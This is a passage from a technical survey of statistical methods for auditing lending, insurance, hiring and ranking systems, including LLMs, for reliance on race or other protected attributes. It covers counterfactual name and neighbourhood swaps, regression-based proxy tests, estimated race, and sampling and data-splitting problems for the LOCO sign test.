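The name can affect decisions even when the gap is near zero. For GPT-oss-120b, the gap was only 0.16 points and not significant, yet the two applications got different decisions in 2,803 pairs, or 12%. If the model is deterministic, each of these pairs refutes the input null for the name. But the differences may have nothing to do with race, since swapping one white name for another might also change some decisions.

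Randomness could also explain some of them. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero and treat the answers as deterministic, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that "Temperature 0 is not determinism". An auditor can measure the randomness by submitting some applications twice unchanged, and the effect of name changes in general by swapping names within one racial group.

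Vohra and Ravikiran ran a similar audit of five newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. To find out what their audit could detect, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The audit estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The lender's auditor could do the same by subtracting 10 points from the logged score of every applicant with A = 1 and checking whether the two-surrogate protocol detects the change. If it doesn't, a non-significant result on the original log is only weak evidence that the model makes no deductions of that size.

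The question's format can also create a gap. In 41,717 paired comparisons, *Beyond the Name* (2026) traced an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 to forced choices and the order of the candidates, not to genuine bias.

### Changing the proxies

These experiments usually use names to stand for race itself, so they show little about other proxies. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, go further and state the borrower's race outright. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, change the neighbourhood and never mention the applicant's race.

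The researchers started from real US mortgage applications in five states, all from areas with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. For each of 8,373 applications, they made a copy that differed in two fields, the area's minority share and its income relative to the surrounding metropolitan area. The new values came from a mostly white area with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models then approved or denied each version.

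Three of the four models denied the minority-area version more often. The gap in denial rates, averaged over 15 combinations of state and group, was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 0.6 for Mistral-7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the others. Telling the model to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama's average gap to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's to 4.6.

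A model with almost no gap in its decisions can still give different reasons for denying the two versions of an application, which an audit of approvals alone would miss. Mistral denied some New York applications from Hispanic areas in both versions. Among these, it gave the vague reason "Other" for 51.3% of the minority-area versions and 7.7% of the white-area versions.

To avoid randomness, Agarwal and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word. They tested the discordant pairs with McNemar's test. The gaps may differ in size in real lending, because real lenders had denied every application in the sample, the prompts contained no credit scores, and the researchers didn't use the prompt format each model was trained on. With so little financial information, the models may have relied more heavily on the neighbourhood.

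The experiment shows that three models rely on the pair of fields. It doesn't show how much each field contributes, although the matching on income suggests that the minority share matters more. It also doesn't show that the models use the neighbourhood to infer the applicant's race. They cited collateral more often for minority areas, so they might instead have been inferring house prices, which would have the same effect on applicants. Because the prompts stated the minority share as a number, the result doesn't show what the models would do with only an address.

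Testing four versions of each application instead of two can separate the effects of two cues. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 résumés. The study crossed a male or female header (name, title and pronouns) with male-coded or female-coded wording, such as "technical lead" or "people manager". Four models then estimated a salary. The table shows how much the male version of each cue raised the estimate when the models played an ordinary recruiter.

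| Model | Male header | Male-coded wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | 1.03% | 0.62% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 2.50% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 3.67% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 3.67% |

An audit that changed only the header would have missed a large part of the gap in every model. But Keita and colleagues point out that the effect of the wording is ambiguous, because a phrase like "business leader" can also be relevant to pay.

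Three of the four models ran at temperature 0.5 and answered once per version of each résumé, so a difference between two versions could be due to chance. This randomness should largely average out over 300 résumés, and the confidence intervals reflect what remains. The only test that repeated identical prompts was a small side experiment with eight résumés and GPT-4o-mini.

Another way to study proxies is to remove them one at a time. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. With all four present, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.972 at identifying the candidate's ethnicity, where 1 is perfect. Removing activities, volunteering and hobbies made little difference, but removing languages as well lowered the score to 0.130. The 18 models in the study also tended to favour résumés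 with markers of Chinese and white men. The removal experiment measured only how well a model can recognise ethnicity, so it doesn't show that languages caused this pattern or that the models inferred ethnicity before choosing.

Looking inside the model can narrow this down. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added a historically Black or a mostly white college to anonymous résumés. A college also signals prestige and region, as the researchers acknowledged. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity linked to race in a separate dataset, the gap between the colleges shrank significantly. This suggests that the models used the college as a sign of race, but the lender's auditor can't run such a test through queries alone.

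## Studies of the recorded outputs of deployed systems

Sometimes an auditor can collect the outputs of a working commercial system but can't look inside it or alter its inputs. None of the studies below uses LOCO, but they face problems that a LOCO audit of such data would share. Some report enough figures to estimate what LOCO would have shown.

### Car insurance quotes in Illinois

In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with claims payouts in four US states. ProPublica reported that some insurers charged 30% more on average in mostly minority zip codes than in whiter ones with similar risk.

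In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) re-analysed the Illinois data, which contain a quote from each of 34 insurers in each of 923 zip codes. Every quote is for the same driver, a 30-year-old female schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents, who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. An insurer's prices therefore vary only with the address. The protected attribute A describes the zip code, not the driver, and equals 1 if at least half the residents are non-white, as in 104 of the zip codes. The average premium was $482 a year in those zip codes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%, although claims cost only 11.6% more per insured vehicle.

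For each insurer, Huang and Hooker fitted the regression

log(price) = constant + β·A + γ·log(risk) + c·Chicago + leftover,

where risk is the state's figure for the average claims cost per insured vehicle, and Chicago marks the city's zip codes. All 34 insurers charged more in minority zip codes after these adjustments, by between 9% and 43%. At the average premium of $370, that is $34 to $158 a year. Huang and Hooker apply the same $370 to every insurer, so these are not the insurers' own dollar gaps.

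### Standard errors for a fixed formula

A quote contains no random noise, because the same driver at the same address always gets the same price. The residuals are the parts of the insurer's formula that the regression fails to reproduce, such as a surcharge for a particular territory, and they may be larger in some kinds of zip code than in others. The textbook standard error of β instead treats them as random noise with the same spread everywhere. Even without noise, the estimate of β is uncertain, because a different sample of zip codes would have given a different value. If these 923 zip codes were the only ones of interest, there would be no sampling error.

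Huang and Hooker replace the textbook formula with one that uses each zip code's own squared leftover, rᵢ²:

(XᵀX)⁻¹ (Σ xᵢxᵢᵀrᵢ²) (XᵀX)⁻¹.

Here xᵢ is the list of the regression's inputs for zip code i, and X is the matrix with these lists as its rows. Statisticians call this the sandwich estimator and have long used it for data with uneven noise. Huang and Hooker use a variant that gives extra weight to the residuals of unusual zip codes.

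The textbook formula can make the standard error too small or too large. Ignoring the other inputs, the correct standard error is 1.65 times the textbook one if the residuals vary twice as much in the 104 minority zip codes as elsewhere, and 0.60 times if they vary half as much. The actual ratios ranged from 0.685 to 1.775, and for 14 insurers they differed from 1 by more than 0.15. The correction changed no verdicts here, because all 34 gaps were significant with either formula.

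LOCO doesn't need the correction, because the sign test never treats a leftover as noise.

### The dispute over risk

The insurance industry rejected ProPublica's findings. James Lynch, chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, objected that the analysis compared the losses of all drivers in a zip code with the premium of a single driver (Lynch, 2017). Insurance regulators in California and Illinois also criticised the methods and conclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017).

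The mismatch could bias the gap in either direction. If claims costs are high in minority zip codes because more of the residents drive badly, the average overstates the risk of insuring a careful teacher there, and the gap at equal risk is larger than the estimate. If careful drivers there face more risk than the average suggests, the gap is smaller than the estimate. Huang and Hooker acknowledge other weaknesses in the risk measure. It covers 2012 to 2014, while the quotes are from 2017, and it doesn't show any insurer's own losses.

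Lynch (2021), in *Rating Automobile Insurance*, cites Illinois figures as evidence that insurers don't overcharge. These appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims. In Chicago the figure was 55.0% for minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% for others, and in the rest of the state it was 57.2% and 58.5%. If these are loss ratios, insurers as a group kept about the same share of premiums in both kinds of neighbourhood. That is good evidence against general overcharging, but it doesn't rule out overcharging by one insurer or of one type of driver.

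Insurers also deny using race. "Race, income, and ethnicity are never collected or used for insurance rating," David Snyder said in the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America's *Insurance Premiums are Based on Risk of Loss*. The Illinois regressions can't disprove this, because an insurer could produce all of these gaps by setting prices by territory, as the postcode lender does. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) likewise reported no evidence that insurers charged more in mostly Black neighbourhoods explicitly because of their racial make-up. It left open whether the insurers' past losses could explain the price differences.

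### The coefficient-shift test

Huang and Hooker also test whether a rating variable W acts as a proxy for A. They fit two regressions, one without A and one with it:

price = μ + φW + γX + leftover

price = μ′ + φ′W + κA + γ′X + leftover.

If the coefficient on W changes when A enters the model, the researchers conclude that W was absorbing some of A's influence. They flag W if the shift, φ − φ′, is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of φ. They chose the 10% threshold by judgement. The only candidate for W in the public data was log risk, which is the auditor's measure and may not be an input to any insurer's formula.

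The usual standard error for the shift adds the variances of the two estimates, as if they came from separate data. But both regressions use the same prices, so the estimates rise and fall together, and the correct variance is

Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2·Cov(φ̂, φ̂′).

Including the covariance made the standard errors 92% smaller on average. All 34 shifts were significant with the corrected formula, whereas none were with the usual one. Sixteen of the shifts also exceeded the 10% threshold. For Farmers Automobile, whose coefficient shifted by 22.2%, the z-value (the shift divided by its standard error) rose from 1.07 to 12.59.

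In two passages, the paper reports that the correction reclassified 17 insurers. The full table lists 34 significant shifts, 16 of them above the threshold, and these counts match the abstract and the conclusion. The figure of 17 is probably left over from an earlier draft.

Huang and Hooker attribute the need for the covariance term to the lack of noise in the prices. But two regressions on the same noisy outcomes would also have correlated estimates, so auditors should include the term in that case too.

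### Problems with the corrected formula

The formula for the shift's variance uses the raw price where the earlier sandwich formula uses the residual. This can't be right in general. Quoting prices in cents instead of dollars adds 4.6 to every log price, which changes the variance the formula gives but not φ or φ′. And if the regression fitted every price perfectly, every sample would give the same coefficients, so the true variance would be zero, but the formula would still give a positive number. As printed, the formula also averages over zip codes where the earlier one sums, which would make the standard error too small by a factor of √923, or about 30.

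A property of linear regression provides an independent check:

φ̂ − φ̂′ = κ̂ × δ̂,

where δ̂ is the coefficient on W in a regression of A on W and X. Since δ̂ depends only on the zip codes, it is the same for every insurer. The published numbers agree with this. Metropolitan Property & Casualty has the largest racial gap and Garrison the smallest, and for both the shift is about 0.09 times the gap. The proxy test therefore rescales the racial gap and adds almost no evidence about individual insurers.

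This also limits how significant a shift can be. If the errors in κ̂ and δ̂ are unrelated, the shift's z-value can't be larger than δ̂'s. The spread of the risk figures implies a standard error of roughly 0.03 for δ̂, which gives a z-value of about 3, but the published z-values range from 4.00 to 15.73. All 34 shifts would probably still be significant with a correct formula, but the evidence looks much weaker than the paper suggests.

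An insurer can exceed the 10% threshold either because its racial gap is large or because its prices barely respond to the state's risk measure. USAA Casualty, with a gap of $35, was flagged at 11.5%, while State Farm, with a gap of $92, was not flagged because its shift was only 7.4% of a much larger coefficient.

### The shift test compared with LOCO

The two regressions in the shift test can serve as g and h in LOCO. With the same other variables included in both regressions, the shift test measures how far one coefficient moves when A is added, while LOCO measures how much the predictions improve. In the earlier example with age, credit history and a score of βA + θZ, the coefficient on credit history shifts by βρ and the LOCO value is β²(1 − ρ²). With β = 1 and ρ = 0.99, these are 0.99 and 0.02, so a close proxy makes the shift large and the LOCO value small. The shift isn't necessarily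 easier to detect, because a high correlation also makes φ̂′ less precise.

A large shift doesn't show that the company uses the proxy. Suppose the direct lender's form has a postcode field that its formula ignores, and 80% of applicants with A = 1 and 20% of the others live in one district. A regression gives that district a coefficient of −18 without race and zero with race, so the shift test wrongly flags the postcode. For the postcode lender, the coefficient is −30 in both regressions, so the test misses the redlining. LOCO also misses it, but correctly flags race for the direct lender.

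The shift test makes more sense when the response variable is claims rather than prices. Huang and Hooker note that the US Federal Trade Commission used it this way to study whether credit-based insurance scores predict claims costs because they are a proxy for race.

The shift test can give a false positive when a company ignores race but uses a non-linear formula. Suppose an insurer charges $300 in low-risk and medium-risk zip codes and $400 in high-risk ones. The three risk bands are equally common, and minority zip codes (A = 1) make up 20%, 20% and 80% of them, respectively. If the auditor codes the bands as 0, 1 and 2, a regression of price on risk alone has a slope of 50. Adding A lowers the slope to 44.4, an 11% shift, and makes prices appear $18.52 higher in minority zip codes at the same risk level.

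LOCO would make the same mistake with linear surrogates. But it can also use a decision tree, which would reproduce these prices exactly with or without A, so every Δ would be zero. The shift test can't use a tree because it compares coefficients, which trees don't have. This limitation matters in Illinois, where the regressions explained only 43.6% of the variation in log prices on average. Some of the reported gaps may come from curves and thresholds that the regressions missed.

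The published figures also imply approximate LOCO values. In a linear regression with n records, dropping a variable raises the mean squared error by a fraction t²/n, where t is the variable's coefficient divided by its textbook standard error. Dropping the minority flag would raise the error by roughly 17% for Metropolitan Property & Casualty and 6% for Garrison. These values come from the same records used to fit the regressions, so LOCO's guarantees don't apply to them.

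On fresh data, the sign test could easily miss the gap at either insurer, because only 11% of the zip codes are minority ones and the flag barely changes the prediction for the others. If the residuals are normally distributed and the other inputs are set aside, knowing the flag improves the prediction in about 55% of zip codes for Metropolitan and 53% for Garrison. With half the zip codes held back for testing, the sign test would detect Metropolitan's gap about 70% of the time and Garrison's about 40%. In the regressions, both gaps are overwhelmingly significant. When the protected group is small, this loss of power is a serious drawback of the sign test, despite its exact guarantee.

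### Auditing a ranking

Some systems produce a ranked list instead of a price or score. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes CONDOR, a four-step audit for someone who has the list and the features of the people on it but can't query the system. It tests the conditional null, with the rank as the output.

1. For every pair of people, compute how similar they are in X, in the protected attributes and in rank.
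2. Remove from the last two similarities whatever similarity in X predicts. This is called residualization, and CONDOR does it with a flexible form of regression.
3. Turn what remains into distances, and measure how closely the distances in rank follow those in the protected attributes. The result is a score from 0 to 1.
4. Turn the score into a p-value with the conditional randomization test, using 1,000 fake versions of the protected attributes.

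CONDOR must estimate how the protected attributes depend on X, so its false-alarm rate is only as reliable as that estimate. Its p-value omits the usual "plus one" correction, but with 1,000 draws this raises a 5% false-alarm rate only to about 5.1%. Holding the ranking fixed also avoids the problem that ranks depend on each other, since one person can't move up without someone else moving down.

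Ferrara proves that the population score is zero when the conditional null is true, but it can also be zero when the null is false. Suppose half the people on a list own their homes, and A is evenly split among owners and renters. The system puts owners with A = 0 and renters with A = 1 at the top in random order, and everyone else below. A has opposite effects among owners and renters, so the effects cancel and the score is zero, as with the covariance measure, though LOCO could detect them.

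Ferrara compared CONDOR with three older measures of conditional dependence, first on artificial lists of 1,000 people. CONDOR gave large p-values when the ranking ignored the protected attributes and small ones when it used them. Partial distance correlation rejected the null hypothesis in almost every setting, even when the hypothesis was true, and a kernel test wrongly rejected it in a few. Conditional mutual information did about as well as CONDOR on the artificial data but gave inconsistent results with real features from COMPAS and US census records. When random noise replaced the protected attribute, only partial distance correlation and the kernel test still rejected the null hypothesis.

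These comparisons favour CONDOR, but they show individual p-values instead of rejection rates over many repetitions, so they don't establish its false-alarm rate. The description also gives two opposite definitions of the parameter linking X to the protected attributes, so it is unclear whether a test should have rejected in one extreme setting.

The final experiment treated five public datasets as black boxes, but the "ranking" in each was the column that the dataset is normally used to predict, such as whether someone has a high income. Most protected attributes appeared to have no influence, while race in the census data appeared to have a direct one. The race result describes incomes rather than any deployed model, just as a LOCO test on repayments describes borrowers.

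CONDOR also tests whether the ranking and the protected attribute are associated overall. For the postcode lender, this test would reject independence but the conditional test would not, which CONDOR interprets as indirect influence. LOCO alone can't distinguish the postcode lender from one whose scores have no connection with race. The duplicate lender would also be classed as indirect influence, although it reads race.

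The reverse pattern, independence overall but dependence given X, can occur if two effects cancel, although Ferrara calls it "causally impossible". For example, the direct lender deducts 30 points for A = 1 and adds 2 points per thousand of income, so the effects cancel if applicants with A = 1 earn exactly 15,000 more than the others.

### When the auditor estimates race

Xin and colleagues measured the consequences of estimating race from names and addresses in North Carolina, where voters report their own race when they register. They matched 1.85 million voters in 100 zip codes to the average monthly premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then assigned each voter the most likely race based on their first name, surname and area. By construction, the premium depends only on zip code, age and sex, so the dataset is a real-world case similar to the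 postcode lender.

Mislabelling mixes the groups. The average premium of the people labelled j is

Σₖ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × (average premium of group k).

When race was self-reported, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. But 22% of the people the method labelled Black were white, and 11% of those it labelled white were Black. These errors alone would reduce the gap to $1.71. The method's 74% accuracy for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. It labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly.

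Xin and colleagues prove that mixing shrinks the differences between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but 140,072 Black voters were labelled white and 82,036 white voters were labelled Black.

The gap measured with estimated race was $3.42, larger than the true one. The formula for mixing assumes that mislabelled people pay the average premium of their true group, but both the estimate and the premium depend partly on area. White voters in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labelled Black and pay the higher local premiums, while Black voters in mostly white areas are more likely to be labelled white and pay lower ones. Adjusting for age, sex and the zip code's income, poverty and unemployment still left the gap too large, at $2.27 instead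 of $1.74. Without these adjustments, using estimated race shrank the gap for Hispanic voters from $3.55 to $3.32 and the gap for Asian voters from $2.04 to $1.77.

### What estimated race does to LOCO

The same errors distort a LOCO test. Write Â for the estimated attribute, and suppose a lender deducts d points for A = 1. If the other features are unrelated to both A and Â, and the labelling errors don't depend on anything else that affects the score, the LOCO value with the estimate is

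ψ̂ = d² × Var(A) × r² = r²ψ,

where r is the correlation between A and Â. If the groups are of equal size and 10% of each is mislabelled, r is 0.8. The direct lender's gap then appears as 24 points instead of 30, and its LOCO value falls from 225 to 144. Among the North Carolina voters who were Black or white and labelled as one of the two, r was 0.63, which would reduce a LOCO value to 40% of its true size.

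If the errors depend on the address, the LOCO value can increase instead. Suppose the auditor's X contains only income, and the auditor estimates race from address alone, assigning A = 1 to everyone in the penalised district and A = 0 to everyone else. This estimate is correct for 80% of applicants. The table gives the gaps in average scores and the LOCO values for the toy lenders.

| Lender | Gap, recorded race | LOCO, recorded race | Gap, estimated race | LOCO, estimated race |
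|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 30 | 225 | 18 | 81 |
| Postcode | 18 | 81 | 30 | 225 |

The two lenders swap places exactly. The sign test is still exact in both cases, but its hypothesis is now about the estimated label.

If X also includes the postcode, the estimate contains no information that X doesn't, so its LOCO value is zero for any lender. The same happens whenever X includes all the fields used to make the estimate, such as surname and address. With recorded race, the direct lender would still have a value of 144. An auditor can avoid the problem by leaving some of those fields out of X, but the test may then reject because the lender uses the missing fields. Xin and colleagues point to a better solution: a trusted third party holds people's recorded race and runs the comparison without revealing anyone's race to the company.

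## How deployed systems break the sampling assumptions

Even when race is recorded, the test's validity also depends on how the auditor samples applicants. The exact sign test treats the sign of each excess error Δ as an independent coin toss, which is correct if the auditor draws applicants independently from one population. Drawing them at random without replacement from a large archive also works, because it only makes the count of positive Δs slightly less variable. Records from a deployed system are rarely sampled in either way. The table lists five common audit designs.

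| Audit design | What the auditor loses | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor invents the profiles | The population described | Real applicants, or weighting |
| Several queries about one person or area | The level | One vote per person or area, or resampling whole areas |
| New queries depend on earlier answers | The level, sometimes the population | A sequential test, or a fresh sample |
| The log contains only approved applicants | The population, and power to detect some effects | Refused applications, or live queries |
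| The lender updates the model midway | A single model to describe, sometimes power | Time-stamped model versions |

### Several records from one area

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 test records, 20 from each of 50 areas, and all the Δs in an area have the same sign. If 30 areas are positive, the auditor counts 600 positive records, and the sign test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. But the 1,000 records amount to only 50 independent observations. A fair coin gives at least 30 heads in 50 tosses about 10% of the time, so the correct p-value is 0.10.

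The test also no longer holds its nominal 5% false-positive rate. It rejects at 527 positive records, and 27 positive areas are enough to reach that number. If each area is equally likely to be positive or negative, the test rejects 34% of the time.

Weaker correlation also does damage. With m records per area and a correlation of ρ between the signs of any two records from the same area, the variance of the count is

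1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what it would be for independent records. For 20 records per area and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 1,000 records are then worth about 345 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate is about 16%. The North Carolina insurance data of Xin and colleagues are an extreme case of clustering, with 1.85 million voters but only 100 zip codes.

The simplest fix is to count each area once, as positive if most of its Δs are positive. The auditor then needs 32 positive areas out of 50. This test is exact if the areas are independent, but its hypothesis is now about the typical area, so a village counts as much as a city. To count every applicant equally, the auditor can estimate the mean Δ and resample whole areas to get a margin of error, as Gao and colleagues did with job adverts. That method is approximate and needs a fair number of areas. With either fix, the auditor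 should also keep each area entirely in the training half or the test half, so that g and h aren't trained on the test applicants' neighbours.

### Looking at the answers before asking again

An auditor who can query a lender's live system might test it in batches and stop as soon as the result is significant. If the auditor runs a nominal 5% sign test after every 100 applicants, up to 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is roughly one in six.

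A sequential test makes this kind of monitoring safe. The auditor starts with a tally of 1, multiplies it by 1.1 for each positive Δ and by 0.9 for every other Δ, and rejects if the tally ever reaches 20. If a positive Δ has at most an even chance, the tally doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to one in 20, so the auditor can stop at any time and for any reason.

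This test has somewhat less power than a sign test with a fixed sample size. If 55% of the population has a positive Δ, it rejects within 1,000 applicants about 85% of the time, compared with 93% for the sign test. An auditor who is free to continue would reject after about 600 applicants on average.

An auditor who finds large Δs among young applicants and then queries more of them has changed the population being sampled, and no stopping rule corrects for that. It is better to explore first, write down the hypothesis, and test it on a new random sample. An auditor searching for mismatched pairs in a deterministic model doesn't need this precaution.

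### Testing on the wrong people

If the auditor draws invented profiles at random, the sign test keeps its level, but only for a population of invented profiles. *P2NIA* bounds the effect of this mismatch on group measures, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates, using total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the shares of the invented and real populations that fall in any one category. The paper proves that for a distance of α, there are populations and a model for which the audit's error is exactly α.

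Errors can be larger when the protected group is small. Suppose the group makes up a tenth of applicants and the lender refuses all of them. If the auditor replaces half of the group's profiles with ones the lender would approve, the distance is only 0.05, but the group's measured approval rate rises from 0% to 50%.

The paper's example is a model trained on Californian census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Among Californians, the model's rate of positive predictions differs between men and women by 0.01. An auditor who used data from another state would misjudge this gap by about 0.13 on average. The paper treats 0.2 as the largest tolerable gap, and reports that an auditor using data from Nebraska, North or South Dakota, Wyoming, Idaho or Utah would wrongly conclude that the model exceeds it. These are errors only if the audit is about Californians. If the platform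 also scored people in Utah, a large gap there would be a real finding.

The sign test can tolerate some difference between the two populations. Once g and h are fixed, applicants with a positive Δ form a fixed category, so their share can differ between the populations by at most the distance. An auditor who is confident that the distance is at most 0.05 can compare the number of positive Δs with the number of heads from a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. With 1,000 test profiles, that raises the threshold from 527 to 577. The mean can differ by any amount unless the auditor can bound the size of Δ, because a few missing applicants might have enormous values.

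Weighting loses less information if the auditor knows how the populations differ. Suppose about half of the 1,000 test profiles are urban, compared with 80% of real applicants, and the populations are otherwise alike. The auditor could give urban profiles a weight of 1.6 and rural ones 0.4, which leaves about as much information as 735 unweighted records. For the exact sign test, which needs unweighted records, the auditor would instead keep all the urban profiles and a random quarter of the rural ones, about 625 in total.

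*P2NIA* proposes that the platform run its model on its own customers' records, disguise the results to protect privacy, and release them as the audit sample. The disguise would cause problems for LOCO. One version randomly changes entries in every column. Some of the postcode lender's postcodes would then be wrong, and race would help predict the score because it carries information about the real postcode. LOCO would reject even though this lender never reads race. Another version generates artificial people, preserving the relationship between the protected attribute, the true outcome and the model's prediction, plus 12 randomly chosen relationships between pairs of columns. That is enough to compare approval rates, but LOCO depends on how race and the score relate to all the other features at once.

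### When refused applicants are missing

Weighting a log of approved applicants can't restore people who had no chance of being recorded. Suppose a lender approves scores of 600 or more, and deducts 30 points from applicants with A = 1 only if they would otherwise score at least 600 but less than 630. Everyone who receives the deduction falls below 600 and is missing from the log. Race makes no difference among approved applicants who match on everything else, so with accurate surrogates the LOCO null is true for this log at any sample size. To detect the deduction, the auditor needs the refused applications or has to submit similar ones.

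If a log contains only approved applicants, LOCO can also flag race when the formula ignores it. Suppose loan officers demand higher scores from applicants with A = 1. If the log lacks one of the formula's inputs, approved applicants with A = 1 will tend to have higher scores than other approved applicants with the same recorded features. The officers' higher cutoff would then cause LOCO to flag race.

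### A model that changes during the audit

Comprehensive audits can take several months, as *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* notes, and the owner may replace the model in that time. Suppose the lender's formula ignores race, but a new version adds 20 points to every score from July onwards. Applicants with A = 1 make up 20% of applicants before the change and 50% afterwards, and both halves of the year have the same number of applications. Over the whole year, applicants with A = 1 then score 6.6 points higher on average than others with the same features. With enough data, a LOCO test on the pooled log would flag race.

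Adding the model version to X fixes this if the lender records which version scored each application. Testing each version separately also works but leaves fewer records for each test. Training on the earlier records and testing on the later ones is risky. If the lender starts deducting points for race in July, surrogates fitted to the spring records can't reflect the deduction, and the test has almost no power to detect it.

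*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* examines whether an audit of the current model can support any conclusion about the next one. Earlier work guaranteed this by requiring the owner to preserve the model's answers on the audited records, which in practice leaves the model almost unchanged. In the new framework, the owner declares a class of models it may switch to. The auditor uses records labelled by the current model to estimate a property, such as the gap in approval rates, and searches the declared class for models with the same value.

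The paper calls a class weakly auditable if a limited number of records is enough to find one such model, to within a chosen error and with a chosen probability. The class is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all of them. Every finite class is auditable in both senses, but some infinite classes are not. The SP dimension, a new measure of a class's complexity, determines how many records are needed to weakly audit the approval gap.

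An update that preserves a gap between groups can still change what the lender relies on. The direct lender's scores differ by 30 points between the groups, and the postcode lender's would too if it deducted 50 points in its district. Switching from one formula to the other would leave the average gap unchanged but start or stop the direct use of race. An auditor concerned with reliance should therefore repeat the test after each update. Every guarantee for an audit also assumes that the audited model is the one used to score customers.

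### What one split can decide

Even with an ideal sample, the surrogates are trained on a random subset of applicants, so the quantities under test are also random, as Rinaldo and colleagues point out. Testing surrogates fitted to all 2,000 applications would require new data.

Splitting the same log differently can reverse the audit's result. Suppose Δ is positive for 1,060 of the 2,000 applicants, whichever half is used for training. A random test half then contains at least the required 527 positive Δs in about 62% of splits, so two auditors who split the log independently would disagree nearly half the time. Unstable training adds to the disagreement.

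*LOCO-AdaMP* tests which of 86 genes help to predict cognitive ability, using gene activity in brain tissue from 507 people. The researchers ran the tests on ten random subsets, each with 70% of the records. LOCO with sample splitting did not flag any single gene in five or more of the subsets.

If an auditor chooses a split after seeing the results, the test's significance level no longer holds. If the auditor tries ten splits at the 5% level and reports the most damning one, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 50%. The auditor can prevent suspicion by publishing the random seed for the split before collecting any scores.

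*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proposes a way to report how much the split matters. It calculates a margin for the p-value. If a second researcher analyzed the same data with different random splits, their p-value would exceed the first by more than this margin only with a chosen probability, such as 5%. The calculation relies on a large-sample approximation. A wide margin would mean that the verdict depends heavily on which splits were drawn.

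### Combining several splits

One way to combine splits is to double the median of their p-values. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% even though the splits reuse the same records. If the null is true in every split, each p-value has at most a 2.5% chance of being 2.5% or less, so on average at most 2.5% of the splits have such a small p-value. The doubled median is 5% or less only if at least half of the splits have one, which can happen at most 5% of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 2.5%.

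The next table applies four valid rules to p-values of 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.20, listed in the order the auditor drew the splits.

| Rule | Combined p-value |
|---|---|
| Twice the median | 0.06 |
| Twice the average | 0.12 |
| Twice the smallest running average | 0.04 |
| The largest p-value | 0.20 |

Four of the five splits are significant on their own, but only one rule for combining them gives a significant result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that no rule that ignores the order of the p-values can lower the factor of two applied to their average. The order helps because p-values from random splits are exchangeable, so the auditor can validly use the smallest running average. The auditor has to choose the rule in advance and can't reorder the splits.

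*Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) proposes merging the intervals from all the splits into one that covers them all, which is the counterpart of taking the largest p-value across the splits. The merged interval is valid but conservative, and the paper uses it mainly to show how sensitive a result is to the split.

The loss of power can be small. With 1,000 test records, the median rule requires at least 532 positive Δs in the median split, compared with 527 for a single split. But each split has its own null, so a rejection shows only that at least one of these nulls is false.

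*Identifying sparse treatment effects in high-dimensional outcome spaces* (2024) describes a related problem. Its method uses part of the data to find which outcomes a treatment affects and the rest to test them. The paper recommends combining p-values from several splits, but each split selects a different subset of outcomes, so the combined p-value doesn't correspond to any one subset. An auditor who used the training half to pick a subgroup of applicants or a proxy pair would have the same problem.

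The number of splits needed depends on the method. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) estimated a treatment effect from 5,735 medical records using 100 splits. For two methods, the median estimate stayed within 0.001 of its final value after 7 and 12 splits, respectively. For two others, which divide the data further, it was still up to 0.004 away after 8 splits. These figures come from one dataset and don't concern LOCO. An auditor should therefore add splits until the median settles, up to a maximum set in advance, and use an order-based rule for the p-value.

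### Avoiding the split with minipatches

*Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance* (Gan, Zheng and Allen, 2022) avoids splitting the data by using minipatch ensembles, which Little and colleagues later applied to pairs of features.

1. Fit 10,000 models, each on a random minipatch of 45 applications and four features.
2. For each applicant, average the predictions of the models that did not train on that applicant. This average replaces g.
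3. Average again, using only the models that also lacked race. This average, over about 7,800 models, replaces h.
4. Compute Δ for all 2,000 applicants, and put a normal interval around the mean.

In a simulation with 500 records and 200 features, this method took 24 seconds, while LOCO with random forests and a data split took 739 seconds.

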